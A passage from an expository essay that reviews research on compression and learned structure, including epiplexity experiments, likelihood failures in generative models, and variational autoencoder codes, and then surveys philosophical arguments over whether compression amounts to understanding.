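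The experiment therefore measured only what a Transformer with at most nine layers can learn when it has to produce the final row without writing out the rows in between. Many trained networks have this limitation, but it is much narrower than a limit on computing time. So the result for rule 30 is not evidence that its output is hard to compute from the starting row.

### Two ways to predict rule 54

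In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that first predict a series of intermediate rows. The intermediate rows counted toward both the computing budget and the code length.

As the budget grew, the direct networks gave shorter total codes and their epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning more of the small shapes that travel across rule 54's background, and more about what happens when those shapes collide. The networks that wrote out 16 rows, one every four steps, did worse than the direct networks until the budget passed a certain size, then suddenly did better. Their total code length and epiplexity both dropped sharply there, probably because they had found the short rule.

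Predicting two, four or eight rows never beat the direct method. Finzi and colleagues suggest that each prediction was still too hard for the extra rows to be worthwhile. A cell's value four steps ahead depends on nine cells, which can form 512 patterns, while its value eight steps ahead depends on 17 cells, which can form 131,072.

So the best description for a network went from long to short as its budget increased, even though the data and the rule stayed the same. But nobody looked for the travelling shapes inside the direct networks. Their extra bits might instead encode many fragments of rows that happen to help, with nothing corresponding to a shape or a collision. We can't tell which is true from the loss and the code length. We might be able to tell with a probe, if changing the part of the state that seemed to carry a shape's position also moved the shape in the forecast.

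Finzi and colleagues expect such a sudden drop to be rare with natural data. A short program that simulates basic physics might in principle predict the weather, but no observer would have enough computing power to run it. More computation should therefore usually reveal more structure. They make a similar point about chess. The rules take a few hundred bytes to state, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but this would take an astronomical amount of time. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

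In another case, the source was simple, but its mechanism didn't help with prediction. The Lorenz system consists of three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, so small errors in the starting point grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues gave a network the starting point to 10 bits of precision and had it predict the state after enough time to lose about 43 bits. The network did no better than one that never saw the starting point. But samples from its forecasts traced out the butterfly-shaped region where the system's states eventually settle. The shape of that region is a property of the system that is hard to see from the equations.

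Premise 4 therefore needs a weaker form for predictors with limited computation. A good predictor must use some regularities of the data, but these may be consequences of the source's mechanism that the mechanism doesn't use. For example, Rule 54 updates each cell without reference to travelling shapes, and a Markov chain draws its symbols without counting them. These regularities are still real, since anyone can check that they hold in new data.

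### Chess with the ending first

Finzi and colleagues used chess games from the website Lichess to test whether such structure is useful beyond the original prediction task. In one version of the data, each game's moves were followed by the final board. In the other, the board came first. The moves determine the final board, so in the first version the board should take almost no extra bits to encode. In the second, the network has to predict the moves that led to a position it has already seen. Neither player had to do this, because they chose their moves without knowing the final board.

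They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on about five billion characters. With enough computation, putting the board first gave higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. With little computation, the order made no difference. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the networks trained with the least computation learned only surface statistics, which would be the same in either order. The Markov chain networks also used symbol frequencies before they learned to count transitions. A predictor that stops training early may therefore learn neither the source's mechanism nor a substitute for it.

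To test whether the extra structure transferred, the researchers took a 10-million-parameter network trained on each order and trained it further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two networks did equally well at solving difficult chess puzzles. The network that had seen the board first was significantly more accurate at judging which side a position favours and by how much. For this task, the networks chose one of nine categories based on scores from the chess engine Stockfish.

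The difference could be due to the format of the data. Each example in the evaluation task was a board followed by the answer. The board-first network had spent all its training reading a board and using it to predict what came next, whereas the other network had only written boards out at the end. The board-first network's advantage on this task might come from practice at reading boards rather than a deeper understanding of positions. It had no advantage on the puzzles, which used lists of moves. An evaluation task that described each position by its moves would help to separate the two explanations.

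### Results from other teams

One team ran all of these experiments, and no other team seems to have published a replication as of October 2026. The follow-up by Qiu and colleagues, which details the coding method behind the estimates, shares three authors with the original work. The estimates depend on which networks and training settings the researchers tried. In experiments that vary the budget, the researchers also smoothed the results by keeping only one point from each training run. A large difference, such as the one between rule 15 and rule 54, should hold under other choices, but the exact budget at which the unrolled networks overtake the direct ones might change.

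In a 2024 study cited by Finzi and colleagues, Shiyang Zhang and colleagues tested the related claim that networks benefit from training on simple programs with complex output. Their networks did better on later tasks after training on automata of rule 54's type than after training on the other types.

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) searched for such programs automatically. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that prints streams of abstract symbols. They scored each version by training a small Transformer on its output and then on ordinary text or code, and kept a rewrite only if it matched or beat the best score so far. On four collections of text and code, the resulting programs led to lower perplexity, a measure of loss, than hand-designed ones. A program found for one kind of data also helped with other kinds. These results support the claim about training more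 directly than they support epiplexity as a measure, because a lower loss on later data does not by itself show how much structure a network learned from the program.

The benefit was mostly faster learning. The best programs that Gu and colleagues found gave a perplexity 0.78 to 1.55 lower than the alternatives after 2,000 steps of further training, but only 0.06 to 0.14 lower after 20,000. Structured data did not always help. On Wikipedia text, a network first trained on data from a published set of hand-designed generators reached a perplexity of 5.69, slightly worse than the 5.60 of a network that started from scratch.

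## Likelihood, sample quality and useful representations in generative models

The experiments with generated programs judged success by a network's loss on later data, as most work on generative models does. A generative model models the distribution of some kind of data, such as text or photographs. Its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the data, so a higher likelihood means a lower log loss and a shorter code. People also judge these models by how convincing their samples look and how useful their internal features are for other tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

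### A model that outputs noise 99% of the time

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a model with a nearly optimal code whose samples are almost all noise. Let p be an excellent model of photographs and let q be a model that picks every pixel value at random. The mixture of the two gives an image x the probability

0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x).

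The mixture draws 99% of its images from q, so nearly all its samples look like static. But it gives every image at least one hundredth of the probability that p does, so its log loss exceeds p's by at most log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits per image. (The same reasoning limited the regret of an investor who splits a stake among several bettors.) A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, so the extra loss is at most about 0.002 bits per value. Theis and colleagues note that the difference in log loss between two real models can be thousands of bits per image. Even if p had a weight of one in a million, the mixture's extra loss would be at most about 20 bits per image.

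A model that stores its training images has the opposite problem. Suppose it generates samples by picking one of 50,000 stored photographs at random and adding noise too faint to see. The samples are convincing because they are copies of real photographs. But if the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a new photograph typically differs from the closest stored one by 30 levels per value, the model needs about 650 bits to encode each value, compared with 8 bits to store it directly. Without the noise, its log loss on a new photograph would be infinite.

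If this store replaces q in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real, and the likelihood is again within 6.64 bits of p's. For data with many values per example, we can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's sample quality from its likelihood, or the reverse.

The noise does little harm when the mixture starts from real data. The odds begin at 99 to 1 in favour of q, but if p uses 3.5 bits per value and q uses 8, a complete photograph shifts them to more than 2^13,800 to 1 in favour of p. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture can therefore still classify images or fill in missing pixels as well as p does. By the same reasoning, a language model built this way would continue a real prompt well but usually write gibberish without one.

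The mixture argument is weaker for short sequences because the penalty is a fixed 6.64 bits per example. That is 0.66 bits per character over ten characters, more than half of Shannon's estimate of the entropy of English, but less than 0.007 over a thousand. The noisy model would show up in a test on many separate short strings but could easily go unnoticed in a test on long documents.

These mixtures are contrived, and earlier researchers had found that, on small image patches, models with better likelihoods produced samples that people more often mistook for real ones. Theis and colleagues warned that this correlation might disappear for models trained with other objectives. Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, are often trained with such objectives. They learn to remove noise from images, and generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.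 One weighting of the errors at different noise levels corresponds to likelihood, but developers often choose another because the images look better. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also left out the likelihood weighting, even though they needed the model's likelihoods.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

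If a model gives high probability to data like its training data, a low likelihood should indicate an unfamiliar kind of input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on flows, which are networks that turn an image into random-looking numbers by reversible steps and can therefore calculate its probability density exactly. The researchers trained a flow called Glow on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, then gave it images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

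After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, Glow used 3.46 bits per value on new photographs from that dataset but only 2.39 on images of house numbers, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single flat colour needed the fewest bits, at 0.59 per value. The effect also appeared in two other types of model, and averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

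The earlier split of average surprise into entropy and KL divergence partly explains this result. A flow trained on house numbers used 2.06 bits per value on new ones, so their entropy is at most that. The flow trained on photographs therefore used at least 0.33 bits per value more than necessary on house numbers, or about 1,000 extra bits per image. It modeled house numbers poorly, but they still took fewer bits than photographs because they are so much simpler.

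*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by combining the likelihood with an estimate of the image's complexity, such as the size of its compressed file. The combined score in effect compares the trained model with a general-purpose one.

The most probable sequence of a thousand tosses of the biased coin is all heads, which has only 152 bits of surprise. A typical sequence, with about 900 heads, has 469. But the all-heads sequence will almost certainly never occur, because typical sequences vastly outnumber it. A test for unfamiliar data should therefore flag surprise far below 469 bits as well as far above it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposed such a test, which detected the unfamiliar images in several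 of the difficult cases. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) applies similar reasoning to images. A region can have high density but so little volume that the model almost never samples from it, which happens when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

Researchers disagree about how much the models themselves contribute to the effect. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that it should be expected from a model that cannot match the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data on both sides of zero has its peak at zero, even if no data fall there. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a better test succeeds with the same kinds of model, so a failed likelihood test doesn't prove that the model is badly calibrated.

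In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) traced the failure to how flows compress images, which is mostly by using correlations between neighbouring pixels. Photographs and images of house numbers share these correlations, so a flow can compress both without learning what either shows. Changing the network's design so that it depended more on an image's content improved detection of out-of-distribution images.

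Better generative models have not removed the effect. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that among flows of different sizes trained on faces, model quality was not strongly associated with the ability to detect other images.

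*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restored the expected order of likelihoods by adding more noise to images that resemble stored training examples less. The method still worked when the flow received only noise instead of the image, which suggests that the detection came mostly from the comparison with the stored examples.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) argue in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that the preference for house numbers is one case of a broader preference for simple data. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that different networks gave them, and nearly all the networks put smooth, simple images at the top. The ranking from one autoregressive model, PixelCNN++, had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size.

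Some agreement is unavoidable, since any good code is shorter for simple images. More surprisingly, Lu and colleagues found that an autoregressive Transformer trained on a single complex photograph ranked the test images in almost the same way as one trained on the full collection, with a correlation of about 0.95. Much of the ranking must therefore come from the design of the network and how it trains.

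Likelihood detects unfamiliar images much better when the model is trained on features instead of pixels. Ding and colleagues passed photographs through DINOv2, a network that learns features from unlabelled images without reconstructing their pixels, and trained a small diffusion model on the result. On average across four collections of unfamiliar images, a familiar image had a higher likelihood than an unfamiliar one 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples worked equally well, so the good result comes mostly from the features.

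### Latent codes that the decoder ignores

A variational autoencoder seems to guarantee useful features, because its decoder has to rebuild each image from the encoder's summary, the latent code. Training minimises the sum of two lengths:

- the rate, which is the average number of bits the code uses to describe the image;
- the distortion, which is the average number of bits still needed to specify the image once the decoder has the code.

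Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that this sum is never less than the entropy of the data, and that an ideal model can make the two equal at any rate from zero up to the entropy. At a rate of zero, the code contains nothing and the decoder models the images unaided, while at the highest rate the code contains the whole image. The likelihood is the same in every case, so it cannot show whether the code is useful.

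A weak decoder that treats pixels separately needs the latent code to coordinate them. A strong autoregressive decoder can infer which handwritten digit it is generating from the first few rows of pixels. With such a decoder, each bit in the code saves at most one bit of distortion, so using the code can at best break even. If the encoder wastes even a little, the total description length is shortest when the code is empty.

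Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with one hidden binary variable. Each observation carried 0.72 bits of information about that variable. Ordinary training produced a model that matched the distribution of the data, but its code carried only 0.0003 bits. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.72 bits, it matched the distribution equally well, and its codes formed two clusters that corresponded to the hidden variable.

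They then trained one design with a strong decoder on handwritten digits, varying the weight on the rate in the training objective. The table shows their results converted to bits per image.

| Weight on the rate | Rate | Distortion | Total | What the reconstructions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 7 | 232 | Almost every pixel |
| 0.15 | 174 | 12 | 185 | The digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 106.9 | 115.8 | The digit and the width of its strokes |
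| 1.1 | 0.0006 | 116.3 | 116.3 | Nothing |

The totals for the last two models differ by half a bit, but one model's code is a compact description of the digit and the other's is empty. With the lowest weight, reconstructions were nearly perfect but new samples were poor.

Even when the decoder uses the code, the code may mix up the factors behind the images, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows. Many image generators now avoid an empty code by first training an autoencoder with little or no weight on the rate, then training a separate diffusion model to generate the autoencoder's codes.

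### Reconstruction and perception

A code that reconstructs images well may be a poor basis for recognising what they show. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) separated photographs into components and ordered them by how much of the variation in pixel values each explains. The components that explain the most are largely broad areas of light and colour, often in the background.

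"Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception" reports results for classifiers trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. A classifier given only the leading principal components of the images, which explain 90% of the variation in pixel values, classified 45% of new images correctly. One given only the trailing components, which explain 20%, reached 55%. An autoencoder that minimises squared error learns the leading components first and the trailing ones much more slowly. Minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising log loss for a forecast that puts a bell curve of fixed width around each predicted value.

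In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten categories. One of each pair also received the category labels, through a small classifier attached to its code. The labels did not change the reconstruction error on either training or new images. Yet among networks with the same error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The information that identifies an object is such a small part of the image that it barely affects the error.

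The conflict between reconstruction and classification depends on the images. The two agreed well for images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, and less well for detailed scenes and fine distinctions between categories. Changing the training task can reduce the conflict. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, and Balestriero and LeCun cite a rise in accuracy from about 50% to 74% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when training used masking. They prove that, in linear networks, adding Gaussian noise to the image has no such benefit for any later task.

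Masking did not close the gap in Ding and colleagues' tests, where a masked autoencoder's features separated familiar from unfamiliar images 64% of the time and features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did so 87% of the time. Both networks had the same architecture and trained on the same photographs.

Developers of image generators have since used such features to improve generation. In 2024 Sihyun Yu and colleagues added a term to a diffusion model's training loss that pulled its internal features toward those of DINOv2, and reported faster training and better images. In 2025 Boyang Zheng and colleagues trained diffusion models to generate the features of a pretrained encoder directly. These results suggest that good features help a network generate images, but that a network learns them slowly by learning to remove noise.

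### Equal loss with unequal features

Language models with the same loss can also learn different features. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used an artificial grammar that builds sentences as trees, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained Transformers to fill in a hidden word, then trained a linear probe to identify grammatical categories in the tree that the words do not show directly.

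| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table, whose features are just its forecasts, predicts perfectly but did worst on both tasks, so the ordinary network's features must have contained something useful beyond its forecasts. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

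Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method. They prove that random variation between training batches pushes a network toward flat settings of its weights among those with the lowest loss. In a flat setting, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter networks had more useful features.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the reason with strings that contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one of which is hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting the visible ones, which takes two internal units. It can predict equally well by combining many units with random weights. They prove that the flattest solution transfers to the new task of counting the excess of one bracket over the other in arbitrary strings.

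These datasets were simplified, and no realistic language model gets close enough to the lowest possible loss to be tested the same way. But the experiments with board games and simulated orbits suggest the same conclusion.

### Where they move together, and why text may differ from pixels

In practice, a model's features usually become more useful as its loss falls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's loss generally correlates strongly with its performance on later tasks, and Huang and colleagues' comparison of language models and OpenAI's experiments with pixels fit this pattern. A model far from the lowest possible loss can still improve by learning more regularities, some of which are useful for other tasks. The counterexamples mostly come from models near the lowest possible loss, or from features that hardly affect the loss.

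Those features make up a smaller share of the information in an image than in a text. Naming the category of a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.3 bits, while Glow uses about 10,600 bits to encode the whole photograph. Finzi and colleagues estimated that most of an image's information is unpredictable variation in individual pixels. A network can therefore cut its loss substantially by modelling texture better while learning very little about objects.

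Text already leaves out most of the equivalent detail, just as a transcript discards most of the bits in Mahoney's example of recorded speech. A text model therefore never has to predict the speaker's voice or the noise in the room, and more of its loss depends on what the writer meant. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since likelihood became a good detector once an encoder had removed much of the pixel detail. But these studies did not compare text and images directly, and their networks and training data also differed.

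Text has some of these problems too. The noise mixture also works for any long document, and Lu and colleagues note that language models give high likelihood to repetitive strings with little meaning. A page that repeats one sentence takes very few bits to encode, for much the same reason that a thousand heads take fewer bits than a typical run of tosses when the coin is biased towards heads.

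## Whether compression is understanding

A generative model can compress its data well and still have features that are of little use for anything else. Even so, several mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers hold that to understand something is to compress it. They don't all mean the same thing by understanding, and their claims face different objections.

### Chaitin's dictum

Gregory Chaitin gave the thesis its best-known form in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, writing that "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and measures its complexity by the program's length in bits. In *The Halting Probability Omega* he credits the main idea to Leibniz. Any set of facts has a theory as complicated as the facts themselves, such as a plain list of them, so a theory is worth having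 only if it is much shorter. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* extends the idea to mathematics, treating the axioms as a program that generates the theorems.

The argument has four premises:

1. To understand a body of facts is to grasp how they depend on one another, so that many of them follow from a few.
2. Facts that follow from others need no separate storage, so whoever grasps the dependence has a shorter description.
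3. Any description much shorter than the facts must use a regularity in them.
4. To use a regularity is to grasp how the facts depend on one another.

Most philosophers would accept something like premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that people can know it is raining just by looking, without knowing what rain is or why it falls, whereas the things we try to understand, such as quantum mechanics, have many connected parts. Premises 2 and 3 are close to coding theory. Nearly all the objections are to premise 4, because a program can use a regularity without anyone seeming to grasp anything.

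For Chaitin, understanding facts means grasping an explanation of them, and a short program that generates the facts is an explanation. In arguing for his prize, Hutter treats understanding as an ability, and his only test is whether a program can restore missing text as well as a person does.

### The student who memorised the proof

The philosopher Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, turned the dictum into a definition that combines a mental state with an ability. In a given context, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Wilkenfeld measures the description's length with a two-part code. The context determines which information is useful, so remembering the fonts in a logic textbook does not help a logic student.

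His main example is the proof that the rules of first-order logic are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A student he knew in graduate school memorised a whole proof of this kind so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been stuck. Trained logicians store less but can produce more, because they remember the rules and the strategy, which is to work through derivations in order of length, and fill in the rest.

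On this account, someone can understand a proof without being able to compress it any further. Understanding is defined by how much a person can generate from what they have stored, and a description that can't be shortened may still generate a great deal. Memorizing something is also compatible with understanding it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table by heart and can also rebuild it from addition, but only the ability to rebuild it counts as understanding.

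On his account, a person can understand something without knowing its causes. General causal claims usually help, since they generate a lot of information, but people also understand theorems, which have no causes.

### Zip files, lookup tables and the Chinese Room

A zip program shortens an encyclopedia by finding repeated strings, without understanding the articles. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding is a state of persons, and that hardly anyone could reconstruct a text or a proof from patterns of symbols as a computer does. This protects his definition but doesn't help Hutter, whose prize goes to programs. Hutter's defenders can answer that compression comes in degrees, and that gzip scores badly on the test because it compresses Wikipedia far less than the leading programs do.

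In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour. It would pass any conversation test of that length, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. His example is an objection to defining understanding by answers alone, but not to the compression thesis, because the table compresses nothing. If the judge types 5,000 characters and English carries about one bit per character, the judge could type around 2^5000, or 10^1505, typical texts. No physical machine could store a reply to each, so any real program that conversed this well would have to use regularities to shorten the table enormously.

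John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is a harder case because its rule book could be compact. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions and get back answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man still understands no Chinese. Critics replied that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do everything in his head, and still not know what any symbol meant.

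Wilkenfeld's definition is compatible with Searle's conclusion that the man doesn't understand Chinese. The man can write a correct answer to a question about a restaurant story but can't tell anyone what the customer ordered. By Hutter's version, the system does understand Chinese, because its answers are as good as a person's. The two sides could agree about every answer and every code length and still disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese.

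### The octopus and the blurry JPEG

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and eventually takes the place of one of the correspondents. It manages small talk, but when a bear appears and the other person asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, so by their definition the octopus has learned only form.

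A defender of compression can say that the messages contain a lot of information about the islands, since people choose their words according to how things are. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) takes a middle position, that models trained on text learn people's simplified mental picture of the world, not the physical world itself. Part of this disagreement could be measured by counting how many examples the octopus would need to match its words to things if it could see the islands. If it needed only a few, it would have already learned most of the structure from the messages, though by Bender and Koller's definition it would have had no meanings until it made those matches.

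In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web because it keeps much of the information but not the exact words, and fills the gaps with plausible inventions. He compared these inventions to the errors of a photocopier that printed the wrong room sizes on a floor plan because its lossy compression had stored a single copy to represent several similar-looking numbers.

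The comparison describes a language model's weights well, but the thesis is about a lossless code, which also records whatever the model failed to predict. The blur appears when someone throws away that record and lets the model guess the details. Chiang also wrote that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, and that GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers showed it had not done so. He thus accepts the link between compression and understanding and denies only that GPT-3 had compressed arithmetic well.

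### Understanding as a model of relations

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same thing. On their account, a system understands a domain if it has a model of how the domain's parts depend on one another, and this model helps it predict and compress data from the domain. They see compression as a by-product of prediction and call it the "representational shadow" of understanding.

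Queloz and Beckmann begin by asking why people have a concept of understanding at all. We depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, but can rarely watch them in enough situations to know how they will cope with an unusual one. Two people may have the same record even though only one of them could handle a fault neither has seen before. Asking them for an explanation, or what would happen if something were different, is quicker than watching them work. Queloz and Beckmann propose that the concept developed as a shortcut for finding people who will stay competent in new conditions, so that we know whom to trust and learn from. This reconstruction is plausible, but they offer no historical evidence for it.

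If the concept has these uses, they argue, it puts four pressures on the understanding people acquire. A person's model has to predict well, and it has to be simple enough to remember and work with. It also has to be easy to demonstrate to others and easy to teach. The last two favour a few principles that someone can state aloud. Queloz and Beckmann write the goal as choosing the model M that minimises

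L(future data | M) + λ × L(M),

where L is a length in bits and λ sets how much simplicity matters. People can only fit past data, and with λ = 1 the formula for past data is the ordinary two-part code. A larger λ suits a theorist looking for a single law, and a smaller one suits an ethnographer recording the details of one culture.

The formula suggests why trained networks are hard to interpret. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor understanding that can be explained or taught, so a network may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to state.

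Some compressions teach us more than others, depending on which regularities they use. A stenographer could copy Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions into shorthand and fill a much thinner book. The shorthand uses regularities in Brahe's notation and would work on other books written the same way, but it doesn't help predict where Venus will be next week. Kepler's laws shorten the same tables by using regularities in the planets' motion. Like the stenographer, a zip program uses real patterns, but only patterns in strings of characters. According to Queloz and Beckmann, every compressor is sensitive to some structure, and the useful question is which structure.

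This is a good repair of premise 4, and it also deals with a difficulty for Chaitin. The shortest program for any data itself looks random, so an astronomer given the shortest program for Brahe's tables would have the best possible compression but understand nothing new until she worked out how it generated the tables.

In logic, too, a shorter system can be harder to follow. The connective ↑, meaning "not both", is enough to define "and", "or", "not" and "if", and in 1917 Jean Nicod reduced propositional logic to a single axiom that uses it. Few people find logic clearer that way. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the shorter vocabulary makes everything else longer, since "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). But anyone can add definitions of the usual connectives for a small fixed number of bits, just as a change of programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The main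 trouble with Nicod's system is that people can't think in it, and a count of bits hardly reflects that. Queloz and Beckmann include ease of use among their pressures, but their formula has no separate term for it.

A more serious gap in their definition is that it requires only a structure-sensitive model that helps with prediction and compression, although they count the ability to answer what-if questions as a sign of understanding. In the earlier example of two machines with linked lights, someone with the wrong machine's program would compress the records as well as possible but wrongly predict what happens when an engineer jams a light. The definition excludes this person only if the data include interventions or "structure" means something that compression does not guarantee.

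### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three cases from the philosophy of science and mathematics to argue that having a world model, even an accurate one, is not enough for understanding. By a world model they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

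The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer, which tests whether a number is prime using dominoes that spring back up after they fall. When the input is 641 dominoes, a domino on the branch that signals a divisor never falls. Using a model that tracks every domino, we could explain this by saying that none of that domino's neighbours fell. A better explanation is that 641 is prime.

The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, from 1990, that every prime one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof uses the positive whole-number solutions of x² + 4yz = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A complicated rule pairs up the solutions and always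 leaves exactly one over, so their number is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up solutions, and because their number is odd, at least one must be left over. In that solution, y equals z. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Many mathematicians can check this proof and still feel that they don't understand it, because it doesn't show where the complicated rule came from.

The third case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Karl Popper argued that to understand this theory, a person must know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Someone could picture the orbits and calculate the jumps without knowing that.

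A world model could include abstract states such as "641 is prime", but Gupta and Pruthi argue that if researchers may add any state they like, the framework explains nothing because it can accommodate every case.

A compression account has a better reply, at least to the domino example, because code length and the computing budget determine which states a predictor uses. A predictor without enough time to simulate every domino would do better to test 641 for divisors directly. Some networks that predict the cellular automaton rule 54 also seem to use descriptions that do not appear in the rule. Researchers could test whether a predictor uses such a state, so the claim could be refuted.

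The reply only partly works for Zagier's proof. A reader who knows the strategy could predict the routine steps, and the steps that remained surprising would be the key ones, but identifying them doesn't explain why anyone would have thought of them. The reply fails for Bohr's atom if the data are only the frequencies of light, because a short code for the frequencies doesn't need to include any history. Bohr's motives matter only if we are trying to understand the theory as an answer to a problem, and Wilkenfeld would say that depends on the context.

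### Human and model concepts

Words for categories also compress. "Bird" covers thousands of species and discards most of what distinguishes them. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models trade detail for compression. The human data came from 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items, such as chairs and robins, fitted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For the comparison, the team extracted the lists of numbers that more than 40 models use to represent the same words, then grouped words with similar lists into clusters.

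The models' clusters broadly matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55, taking the best layer of each. BERT, a 2018 design that learns by filling in missing words, reached 0.60 with 340 million parameters, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The models did much worse at judging which members of a category are typical. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models that generate text, the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2.

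Shani and colleagues then scored each way of grouping the words by adding two quantities, with lower totals being better:

- the bits needed to name an item's category, which is log₂ 10 = 3.32 for ten categories of equal size;
- the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their category.

The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more nuance and allow more flexible reasoning.

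The score favours the models because their clustering method minimises the squared distance within each cluster, which is half of what the score measures, whereas people never chose their categories that way. The comparison also provides little evidence about lossless compression, since it measures how tidily single words fall into groups, not how well a model predicts text. Among 13 models, the score had a correlation of −0.20 with results on MMLU exam questions. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about half the time, so this neither supports nor rules out a link.

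Other work finds that human categories are close to optimal. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes a proposal by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues that languages' colour words come close to the best possible balance between a simple vocabulary and accurate guesses by a listener about which colour the speaker saw. Researchers have since applied the method to pronouns, tense, and words such as "this" and "that", according to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026).

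These results are compatible because they measure what a category preserves in different ways. Zaslavsky's method measures how much a word tells the listener. Shani and colleagues had no such outside purpose to measure against, so they used distances between words. A category whose members are far apart can look wasteful by that measure and still serve a listener well.

### Which disputes are about facts

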